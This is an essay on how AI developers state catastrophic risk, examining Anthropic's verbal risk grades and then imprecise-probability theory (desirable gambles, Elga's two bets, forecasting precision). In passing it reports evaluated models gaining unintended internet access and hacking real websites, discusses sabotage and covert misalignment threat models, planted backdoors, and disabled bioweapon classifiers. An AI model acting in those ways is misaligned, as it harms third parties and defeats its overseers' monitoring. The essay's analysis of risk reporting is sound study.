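# Desirable gambles, lower previsions and single probabilities as statements of catastrophic AI risk

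## How AI developers state catastrophic risk, and what would make a statement honest

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish assessments of whether those systems could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty biological attack or a loss of human control over AI. The evidence is limited because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale. Assessors can't count past cases, so they have to judge from tests, smaller incidents and argument.

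A developer can state catastrophic risk as a single probability, a grade in words ("very low"), a range of probabilities, or a list of the bets it would accept on the outcome. The last option comes from the theory of desirable gambles, which the statistician Peter Walley and others developed for people whose evidence does not support a single number. Defenders of the single probability think this theory gives up too much precision. Other critics think it still requires too much, and that a developer should report only the strength of its evidence or give no number at all. Most of this dispute comes from statistics and decision theory and predates modern AI. AI developers face it whenever they have to state their overall risk.

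### Grades in words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful case because it publishes its assessments at length. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. "Catastrophic" here refers to the most severe potential harms, including existential threats. The general definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

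On its website Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The results nevertheless come in words. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the policy, has these four grades:

| Threat | What would happen | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organisation that relies on it, which raises the risk of a later catastrophe | Very low but not negligible |
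| Automated research | Models speed up technical fields so much that they upset the balance of power, or pursue dangerous goals of their own | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to get such weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create new weapons, with damage potentially far beyond COVID-19 | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

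The summary gives no number for any of these phrases. A reader can rank them roughly but cannot tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million, or how much lower it is than "low".

Anthropic has also kept the description "very low" while reporting that the risk had risen. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models.

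The February document does use numbers, but to describe how much damage sabotage could do if it happened. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example that successful sabotage could raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by 50% or more, relative to its previous level. The same passage describes the likelihood of sabotage in words, with two illustrative cases, one "very unlikely" and the other "highly plausible".

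### The move from "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Misalignment means roughly that a model acts on aims its developers would reject. A news story on Webull attributed the change partly to greater uncertainty after those incidents, and said Anthropic still thought the misbehaviour it knew about was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

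The argument behind the grade is more elaborate than in February. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims on misalignment, with headings such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and "Threat modeling is sufficient". A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, explains how the claims fit together. Anthropic defines risk as the expected total catastrophic harm that misaligned models cause and safeguards fail to stop. This measure multiplies probability by the amount of harm, rather than giving a probability alone, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 units of harm counts the same as a 1 in 10 chance of 10 units.

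Anthropic then splits most of the risk by kind of misalignment and factors each part:

risk = (probability that the misalignment exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that safeguards miss)

"Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a wide range of inputs. "Context-dependent" misalignment shows up only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss them. These are the grades as the LessWrong walkthrough collects them:

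| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not mentioned | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Single grade for probability and harm together: low | (same grade) | Low |

The formula is fine, but its result depends on which numbers the words stand for. In the top row, with harm measured as a fraction of the worst case, two "lows" multiply to 1 in 100 if "low" means a tenth, but to 1 in a million if it means a thousandth. The middle row leaves the harm blank, though one would expect it to be the largest of all, since a pervasively misaligned model that nobody has noticed is close to the worst case Anthropic considers.

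The August document does contain a section of definitions, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The definitions cover misalignment and sort it into kinds, such as coherent, pervasive, known, severe and unmitigated. Neither this review nor the LessWrong walkthrough mentions any numerical meaning for "low" or "very low".

The last step of the argument is odd. In thezvi's paraphrase, Anthropic holds that its claims make the covered risk "very low", but then assesses it as "only low due to increased uncertainty". The company publishes a higher risk grade than its argument implies because it trusts the argument less than it did before.

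There were good reasons to trust it less. Several of the claims assume that Anthropic would have noticed serious misalignment by now, which requires the models to be bad at acting covertly. But thezvi points out that models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this out only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. This doesn't prove that the models are covertly misaligned, but it weakens the premise that Anthropic would have noticed, and many of the other claims fail if that premise is false.

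A defender of single probabilities can say that Anthropic did the right thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance the argument is sound, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000, and a 10% chance it is broken, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The average is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

or about 1 in 900. That is some eleven times the figure the argument gives when taken at face value, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the branch where the argument is wrong. Doubt about a reassuring argument ought to push the estimate up.

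Readers can't tell from the word "low" which of two situations a developer is in. Suppose one developer has solid evidence that its risk is about 1 in 900, another has an argument for 1 in 10,000 that it only partly believes, and both publish "low". The first has little left to learn and has to decide whether to add safeguards. The second should test the premise it doubts, which could change its estimate greatly in either direction. Anthropic uses one scale both for how large it thinks the risk is and for how much it trusts its estimate, so readers cannot separate the two.

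The February statement, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", gave the estimate and the doubt separately. In August, the grade for automated research also went up from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic separately said that it was less confident in the assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements in the models. A reader cannot tell whether the new grade already accounts for that loss of confidence.

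### Right grade, weak argument

A grade can be reasonable even when the argument for it is poor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February section on automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. METR thought the answers were little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the response options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Its argument also left out the possibility that models speed up AI research a great deal before they can automate all of it.

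METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of the model and the absence of any public report since release that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic planned revisions in response, but METR's verdict on the argument is the same in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

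The problem with the February grades for biological weapons was a missing fact. Anthropic's safeguards there include classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, over 11 months, and downgraded its February verdict. METR had objected to an inference from evidence that everyone could see, but in this case more careful wording of the grade could not have supplied the missing fact.

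### A researcher's number

In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). This seems to contradict the company's grade of "low", or to show that the company says one thing while its staff believe another.

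The researcher's figure is about AI in general, from any developer, at some point in the future. The August grade is about the harm that particular Anthropic models, as they stood on 15 July 2026, might cause. Someone can think the first risk is likely to materialize and the second very unlikely to.

The February footnote helps to show how both statements can come from one consistent view of the world. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe from all sources is 10%, and successful sabotage by a Claude model would raise it by half, to 15%. If the chance of such sabotage is 1 in 100, it adds 0.05 percentage points to the total. Only the 1 in 100 is made up, but the example cannot show that Anthropic's staff actually hold this view.

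"More than 10%" is also only a lower bound, consistent with a belief of 11% or of 80%. Anthropic made an even weaker statement to investors in October, when it told them it was possible that its models would develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). "Possible" rules out only a probability of zero. That may be enough for a warning to investors, but it is close to useless for deciding whether to release a model.

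### Events, gambles and prices

In probability theory, a standard way to make such statements comparable is to ask what bets the speaker would take. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed versions of this method in the 1920s and 1930s.

A statement of risk should start with an event, meaning something that definitely happens or definitely doesn't. "AI goes badly" is too vague to count. "Before 2030, an action by one of these named models leads to more than a million deaths" is much closer, though people could still argue about "leads to". Most of the difficulty in comparing the researcher's figure with the company's grade came from how the events were defined.

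A gamble is a payoff that depends on which of several possible states turns out to be true. The simplest kind pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. Other gambles have many possible payoffs. For example, a gamble can pay in proportion to the amount of harm, and its fair price is then the "expected harm" in Anthropic's August definition. Theorists count payoffs in utility, which measures how much the person values an outcome, rather than in money, because 100 dollars after a catastrophe may be worth much less to the winner than 100 dollars today. A gamble is desirable, or acceptable, to a person who would take it rather than keep what they have.

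Now take the bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and let someone name a price at which they would buy it or sell it with equal readiness. On the betting account, that price is their probability for the event. If the price is 0.02, the buyer gains 0.98 when the event happens and loses 0.02 when it doesn't. With a probability of 0.02 the expected gain is

0.02 × 0.98 − 0.98 × 0.02 = 0,

so neither side of the deal has an advantage. A person who is unsure may prefer to name two prices, a low one for buying and a higher one for selling, and these are what Walley's theory calls the lower and upper prevision. The researcher's "more than 10%" works as a buying price: it commits the speaker to pay 10 for a bet that returns 100. It includes no selling price at all.

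Prices have one big advantage over grades, which is that an outsider can check whether they fit together. Imagine an analyst who names fair prices for three bets, each of which pays 100:

- 2 for "the first AI catastrophe this decade comes from misalignment"
- 3 for "the first AI catastrophe this decade comes from human misuse"
- 4 for "there is an AI catastrophe this decade, from one cause or the other"

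Each price looks sensible when taken alone. But the prices are fair by the analyst's own account, so the analyst must be willing to trade on either side. An opponent sells the analyst the first two bets, for 5 in total, and buys the third from the analyst for 4. Assume that misalignment and misuse are the only causes and that the first catastrophe has just one of them. The analyst's gains and losses are then:

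| What happens | Misalignment bet (bought at 2) | Misuse bet (bought at 3) | "Either cause" bet (sold at 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment comes first | +98 | −3 | −96 | −1 |
| Misuse comes first | −2 | +97 | −96 | −1 |
| No catastrophe | −2 | −3 | +4 | −1 |

The analyst loses 1 whatever happens, which is a sure loss. The opponent could cause it with arithmetic alone, without knowing anything about AI. The analyst's mistake was to price the whole below the sum of its parts, and raising the third price to 5 removes the loss.

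Avoiding sure loss is a weak test. It detects prices that are inconsistent with each other, but consistent prices can pass it and still be wrong. Prices of 30, 60 and 90 would also pass, and so would prices of zero throughout.

Still, the August grades show why a test like this is useful. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that somebody plants in a model, is "low". thezvi noticed that the total risk, which includes this one, therefore cannot be below "low", however strong the rest of the argument is. If so, the overall grade in August could not have been "very low", and Anthropic would have had to publish "low" even if it had felt no extra uncertainty. Anyone could have seen this by adding up the claims if they had been stated as prices, but because they were stated in words, it took a careful reader, who still can't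 say by how much the total would have been off.

### What "honest" could mean

Anthropic's policy commits it to Risk Reports that are "direct, candid, and informative about how we see the risks". A statement can meet some of these criteria and fail the rest.

METR's standard was support. A statement is honest in this sense if it claims no more than the evidence justifies. METR thought the February grade on automated research failed this standard, even though it thought the grade was correct. Support is the easiest sense of honesty for an outsider to check, because the evidence and reasoning are in the document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August document, which was enough for a fairly light review of its argument. Anthropic had the right to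 veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

A reviewer cannot tell from a report whether Anthropic's staff believe what they wrote. People usually mean this kind of honesty, reporting what one actually thinks, when they call someone a liar. A statement can be sincere without being supported by the facts, and this happens often, as does the reverse. If Anthropic's staff did not know that the classifiers were off when they wrote the February report, they may have been sincere about a grade that the facts did not support. Someone who privately expects disaster, on the other hand, may publish only what they can prove. The August grade is harder to judge, because the company's belief could have been the "very low" that came out of its argument or the "low" that came out of its doubts about the argument. On the averaging view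 above, the belief is the figure that takes the doubts into account, so "low" is the sincere report. Forecasting researchers try to secure sincerity with scoring rules, which pay people in a way that makes reporting their true belief the most profitable answer, but these rules cannot score a grade given in words.

A careful speaker also tries to prevent false impressions, which even a sincere and well-supported statement can leave. Readers who see "very low" in one report and "low" in the next will naturally think that Anthropic has new evidence of greater danger, when part of the change was that its trust in its own tests had changed. Readers who hear "more than 10%" may take it for a best guess of about 10%, or for a statement about Claude. The survey answer that METR found among the noes is a small example of the same problem, since anyone who relied on the summary would have believed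 that one more person had said no.

These standards can conflict, and the clearest case is a developer that says only that the probability of catastrophe is between 0 and 1. No evidence could show that this range is too narrow. But suppose the people who wrote the statement would privately be willing to pay 5 for a bet that returns 100 if there is a catastrophe, and to sell the same bet for 20. Then they believe the probability is roughly between 5% and 20%, but they have told readers who needed that narrower range nothing about it.

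## The case for a single probability

People who would buy a catastrophe bet for 5 and sell it for 20 may be offered a price of 12, at which they can buy, sell or walk away. Defenders of single probabilities think that people who choose consistently across many such offers will behave as if they had a single probability in mind, whether or not they could state it. The idea goes back to Ramsey, who started from preferences among options, and de Finetti, who started from a single two-way price. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions on preferences that together imply both a probability and a utility scale.

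### From preferences to one number

A simplified version of the argument compares a sure payment of x with a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Anyone who takes the event seriously but isn't almost certain of it prefers the ticket when x is close to 0 and the money when x is close to 1. Their preference switches somewhere in between, and it can't switch back, because someone who prefers the ticket to 0.3, and 0.3 to 0.2, must also prefer the ticket to 0.2.

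They also can't be indifferent over a range of prices. If the ticket were exactly as good as both 0.2 and 0.3, then 0.2 would be as good as 0.3, which nobody believes. So the switch happens at a single price, which is the person's probability for the event. The probabilities of different events must then fit together to avoid a sure loss like the one faced by the analyst who priced the whole below the sum of its parts.

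This argument assumes that for every x, the person prefers the ticket, prefers the money or finds the two equally good. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that defenders of ranges deny that rationality requires it. They can accept every other step. Without completeness, there may be prices, say from 0.05 to 0.20, at which the person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good.

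Being undecided differs from being indifferent because a small bonus usually doesn't settle the choice. Someone who is indifferent between the ticket and 0.12 will take 0.13 over the ticket, but someone who is undecided at 0.12 will probably still be undecided at 0.13.

Defenders of completeness reply that people have to choose in the end and that what they choose is what they prefer, so nobody is undecided once a bet is offered. But declining to pay 12 for the catastrophe bet shows only that a person acts as if its probability were 12% or less. To infer a single probability, an observer needs many choices that all fit the same number, and an undecided person may buy at 12 on Monday and decline on Tuesday. Forced choice therefore doesn't show that everyone already has a single probability. Defenders of completeness need the further claim that people *ought* to choose as if they had one, because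 otherwise they lose out.

Nobody in this debate thinks that real people have exact probabilities for everything. Defenders of the single number attribute this only to limited computing power and poor introspection. Their opponents think that even a perfect reasoner would lack an exact probability when the evidence is thin. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that someone with complete preferences in such a case is not "giving evidence its due".

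### Elga's two bets

The best-known attempt to show what the undecided person loses is *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, by the philosopher Adam Elga (2010). It starts with a case that favours ranges. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and the person has to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. An answer of 54% looks no better than 18% or 91%. Elga grants that a range such as 10% to 80% is a very natural response, but argues that it causes problems when the person has to act on it.

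Let H be any claim for which the person has that range. Someone offers them bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

The person knows in advance that both offers are coming. They learn nothing about H in between, they don't change their mind about it, and they value each extra dollar equally. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person in this position accepts at least one of the bets, because refusing both is worse than accepting both, whether or not H is true.

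Anyone with a single probability p meets this condition. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every value of p is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so at least one bet always has a positive expected value.

For the person with the range, bet A is worth anything from −5 to 12.5, and bet B anything from −7.5 to 10. It seems natural to treat each bet as optional, which means the person may refuse both and end up with nothing. Elga points out that several well-known decision rules for ranges permit this, including all those Walley describes.

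The bets are easier to judge as trades. Accepting B amounts to buying a ticket for 10 that pays 25 if H is true. Accepting A amounts to selling the same ticket for 15. A person who refuses both passes up the chance to buy the ticket for 10 and sell it for 15.

Still, someone who turns down both bets has not suffered a sure loss. They end with what they had, so Elga's premise is stronger than the consistency test that the analyst failed. Walley's theory would also have them accept the two bets as a package, because together the bets pay 5 for certain and the theory counts every certain gain as desirable. Elga's set-up offers the bets only separately.

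### Replies to the two bets

A defender of ranges could give the person a stricter rule for acting, such as betting by the midpoint, which Elga considers. For a range of 10% to 80%, the midpoint is 45%. This rule prevents the person from refusing both bets, but it also makes a ticket that pays 100 worth exactly 45 to them. Someone who thinks an exact probability is unjustified should think the same of an exact price.

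Another proposal is that choosing narrows the range. Someone who refuses A drops every probability below 60% and so wants B when it arrives. Elga objects that people would then have to change their minds without evidence. Someone who puts on a rain poncho, for example, would have to become confident of rain just because of what they are wearing. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that it can be rational to move arbitrarily from a range to a single number, though never the other way round. Their argument doesn't rescue the proposal, because it makes narrowing permissible and the proposal needs it to be compulsory.

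The reply from planning does not require any change in beliefs. On this view, a person who refuses A plans at the same time to accept B, and then does so. A similar view leaves out the plans and rules out refusing both A and B, though it allows refusing either one alone. Elga answers both views with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused A and is now offered B. In another, she is offered B but was never offered A. Her money, her beliefs about H and the possible results of B are the same in both situations. If she may refuse B in the second, it is hard to see why she may not in the first.

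I think Sally's case works against anyone who puts the mistake in the second refusal. But the mistake doesn't have to be there.

Someone who considers both offers from the start has four options: take both, take only A, take only B, or take neither. Taking neither is worse than taking both whatever happens, so any sensible rule for choosing with a range of probabilities excludes it. A person can end up refusing both only if they decide on one offer at a time, without knowing what they will do next.

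Several philosophers built their reply on this point, with a cautious rule called maximin. A person who follows maximin works out the lowest expected value of each option across their range, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. With a range of 10% to 80%, they can predict their second choice before they make the first:

| First choice | Lowest value if they then accept B | Lowest value if they then refuse B | What they will do |
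|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A | 5 | −5 | Accept B |
| Refuse A | −7.5 | 0 | Refuse B |

Accepting A therefore leads to a sure gain of 5, and refusing it leads to 0. The person accepts A and then B, following a rule for ranges throughout without needing a single probability.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that his argument does not rule out maximin, and credits the point to Teddy Seidenfeld and, independently, to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue that a person with a range of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong.

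Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* gives the most careful version. It proves that maximin always avoids the double refusal if the person knows their own range, is certain that it will not change, remembers their first choice, and is certain that they will choose rationally the second time. More permissive rules fail even under these conditions. One such rule allows any option that comes out best under at least one probability in the range, and a person who follows it can still refuse both bets. Chandler also complains that Elga never argues for the main premise and only invites readers to find the double refusal irrational. This complaint is fair but does not weaken Elga's argument much, since most people do find the double refusal irrational once they see the trades.

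Maximin has its own problem. Elga notes that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. The statistician I. J. Good showed that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation for someone with a single probability. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2015) shows that this result does not hold for the plausible existing rules for ranges. Evidence can even widen a range, which statisticians call dilation. A rule that sometimes favours ignorance has a serious drawback for anyone whose job is to find out how dangerous something is.

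Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, raises another objection to the maximin reply, which works only if people can predict their own second choice. Mahtani thinks that people with ranges of probabilities usually can't. Such a person, asked to pay 0.45 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains in London on a distant New Year's Day, wavers, then decides on a whim, and could easily have decided the other way on the same evidence. Mahtani asks why anyone would say that these people lack a single probability if their bets were perfectly stable.

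A person who follows maximin with a range of 5% to 20% will reliably pay up to 5 for a bet that returns 100 and refuse to sell it for less than 20. Both prices are stable, and no single probability fits them. Mahtani is probably right about ordinary people who have never thought about decision rules, but the objection has much less force against an institution that writes its rule down and follows it.

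So the two bets count against permissive rules for acting on a range, not against ranges themselves. But each rule that defenders of ranges offer either permits refusing both bets or has some other drawback, and a person with a single probability has neither problem.

### What rounding costs forecasters

A critic of single numbers might accept all this and still say that the numbers are made up. If they are, making them less precise should not make them less accurate. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 888,328 forecasts of world politics, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence agency.

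The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower is better. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and scored it again. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%. These are the average increases in error:

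| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year. Rounding increased their errors by such large percentages partly because their original errors were tiny and partly because a few questions pull the average up (the median increase with two bins was 142%). Still, rounding clearly destroyed more information for better forecasters, which is evidence against the idea that the extra digits were noise.

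US intelligence analysts use seven phrases with published numerical ranges. "Even chance", for instance, covers 45% to 55%. Rounding forecasts to those phrases reduced the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. The forecasters gave numbers and the researchers rounded them, so this figure measures only the accuracy lost when a reader takes each phrase to mean the midpoint of its range. It doesn't include any harm from misreading the phrases. Anthropic's "low" and "very low" have no published ranges, so a reader can't convert them to midpoints.

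Even the best forecasters were not precise in the philosophers' sense. About three-quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, and the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 bins of probability, each about nine points wide. These results are good evidence for saying 30% instead of "unlikely", but they provide no support for the extra precision of 31.4%.

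When this evidence is applied to a rare event, the lack of a precedent is less of a problem than it seems, because many of the questions were about one-off events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note the old doubt about whether unique events can have probabilities, and the reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on what it is compared with. Forecasters can evidently do better than chance on questions without an exact precedent.

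The evidence is less clear for rare events. For forecasts below about 14%, rounding to seven equal bins raised the superforecasters' error by 86% on average. For forecasters as a whole, the average rose by 3.4%, but the median fell by 0.5%. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding these extreme forecasts made the whole group more accurate. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman has said of related work that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. That fits the superforecasters' results, but not those of the whole group.

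And "rare" in a tournament means a few per cent. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 10,000. The expected Brier score gets worse by

(0.001 − 0.0001)² = 0.00000081,

less than a millionth, when the average score in the study was 0.153. A tournament would need an enormous number of such questions to notice the error, though it is a factor of ten. The average forecast also came only 76 days before its question closed. The study therefore supports numbers for ordinary political questions over a few months. Whether anyone can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 over several years is something it could not have measured.

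### Doubt as a spread of probabilities

Friedman and colleagues also took a side in the theoretical dispute by scoring every bin at its midpoint. They reason that if a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, the range conveys the same expected value as its midpoint. This is correct for someone who spreads their belief evenly over the range. Many defenders of single probabilities would describe doubt in this way, as a distribution over the possible values of the probability.

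Giving a distribution over probabilities meets the complaint that a single number hides how much its author knows. The two developers discussed earlier both have estimates that average about 1 in 900. The first developer's distribution has a narrow peak at that value, while the second's has a tall peak at 1 in 10,000 and a small one at 1 in 100, for the 10% chance that its argument is broken. A reader who sees both distributions can tell that the second developer should check its argument. The 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk* is an early example for AI, and presented the chance of catastrophe as a distribution instead of one figure.

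The spread makes no difference to a single bet, however. Suppose a gamble pays a if the event happens and b if it doesn't, and write m for the mean of the distribution over the probability p. The expected payoff is the average of

p × a + (1 − p) × b,

which is

m × a + (1 − m) × b.

When someone spreads their belief over several possible chances of an event, only the mean affects which gambles on the event they accept. Someone who spreads their belief evenly from 0 to 0.02 has a mean of 0.01, so they accept the same gambles as someone who is certain that the chance is 0.01. Both will buy a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens at a price of 0.009, and both will sell it at 0.011. Someone with a range from 0 to 0.02 and no weights inside it may do neither. To a defender of ranges, this shows that a distribution is still a single probability with superfluous detail.

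The spread matters as soon as there is more than one event, so calling it "decoration" is unfair. Suppose a developer faces the same unknown chance of catastrophe at each of 100 deployments, and all of them go safely. The person who was certain of 1% still says 1% for the next deployment. The person with the even spread now says about 0.7%, because a safe record is more likely if the chance was low all along. Before the first deployment, the person who was certain would have paid 1/10,000 of the payout for a bet on catastrophe in both of the first two deployments, and the other would have paid about 1/7,500. A person's distribution therefore determines how they will learn from evidence, which can't be worked out from their price for one bet.

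The remaining complaint is that a distribution requires even more made-up detail than a single number does, such as the 10% for a broken argument. In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (2019), the philosopher Jennifer Carr raises the same problem for ranges, asking why the evidence about the stranger's bag should support a range of 20% to 80% rather than 20% to 80.001%. If murky evidence can't single out one number, it can't single out two endpoints either. Defenders of ranges can reply that several ranges are reasonable, but defenders of single numbers can say the same about numbers. Carr concludes that murky evidence calls at most for uncertainty about which probability to have, not for a probability that is itself a range.

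This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that evidence determines an exact range. It is weaker against Walley, who, as Carr acknowledges, usually treats a range as an incomplete description of what a person believes. The endpoints then reflect only the bets the person has so far said they would take. Someone who would pay 5 for a catastrophe bet but hasn't decided about 6 can say so without claiming that the evidence supports a cutoff between the two.

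## The case for sets of desirable gambles

The theory of desirable gambles starts from separate judgments, such as a willingness to pay 5 for a bet on catastrophe. A person lists the gambles they would accept, and the theory's rules determine what else the list commits them to. Probabilities are derived last, from these commitments. The result is a range of probabilities unless the list settles every possible offer, in which case it is a single number.

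### From one price to two

De Finetti asked people for a single price at which they would buy or sell a bet. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith let them name separate prices for buying and selling. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) describes de Finetti's bettor as the special case in which the two prices are equal.

De Finetti read Smith's paper and was not persuaded. In a joint reply in 1962, he and Savage found it odd to avoid naming one exact number by naming two, which is close to the complaint Carr made decades later. They also compared a range of probabilities to the area of a triangle when someone knows only its longest and shortest sides. That person can only place the area between two limits, but the triangle still has one definite area. On this view, a range describes incomplete knowledge of an exact probability that already exists.

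The comparison assumes the point in dispute. A triangle has an area whether or not anyone measures it, but a person who has never decided what they would pay for a catastrophe bet may have no price to discover. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, allows for both possibilities: the person may have no preference, or may have one they can't work out. Smith's two prices can be used in either case, because they record only the trades the person is ready to make.

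Peter Williams took the next step in 1975. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) describes how he asked only whether a person would accept a given gamble, rather than asking for prices, and derived the two prices from the answers. Williams's report had few readers and did not appear in print until 2007. De Finetti saw it and, according to Williams, found it too close to formal logic. The theory does work much like deduction, but that does not seem to be a fault.

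Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* built on both Smith and Williams and became the standard treatment. The book mostly works with prices. Walley's later paper *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999; journal version 2000) compared eight kinds of model and concluded that sets of desirable gambles, or the equivalent preference orderings, were the best candidates for a general theory.

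### Why Walley starts from gambles

Someone with a single probability for every state can express their beliefs using only bets that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, because those probabilities fix the expected value of every other gamble. Probability ranges for events don't fix the ranges of expected value for other gambles, and Walley uses a football match to show why.

Suppose someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgments put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. If the person publishes only these ranges, a reader can satisfy all of them with probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss. A draw is then more likely than a win, which contradicts the person's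 second judgment.

The lost judgment matters for betting. A gamble that pays 1 for a win, costs 1 for a draw and does nothing for a loss has an expected value of at least 0 on the original judgments, but a reader who has only the ranges can't rule out an expected value of −1/6. If we learn that the home team did not lose, the original judgments give a win a probability of at least 1/2, while the ranges guarantee only 2/5.

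A gamble can express the lost judgment directly. Thinking a win at least as likely as a draw means accepting the gamble just described, or at least accepting it with an arbitrarily small bonus. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* lists several such translations. For example, "E is twice as probable as F" becomes a gamble that pays 1 if E happens and loses 2 if F happens. People who know a subject well can often make such comparisons before they can give percentages, and a theory built on events cannot express them.

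Buying prices for all gambles, not only for bets on events, would solve the football problem. Walley had another reason for preferring sets of gambles to prices, which concerns gambles whose buying price is exactly zero. Suppose a coin is tossed twice and each toss is as likely to land heads as tails, but the second may depend on the first in any way. The second result might always be the opposite of the first, so the lower probability of two matching results is 0. If the results do match, the earlier prices don't settle how likely it is that both are heads. Both "exactly 1/2" and "anywhere from 0 to 1" are consistent with those prices. A set of gambles can settle it, because the set also shows which of the zero-priced gambles the person would take.

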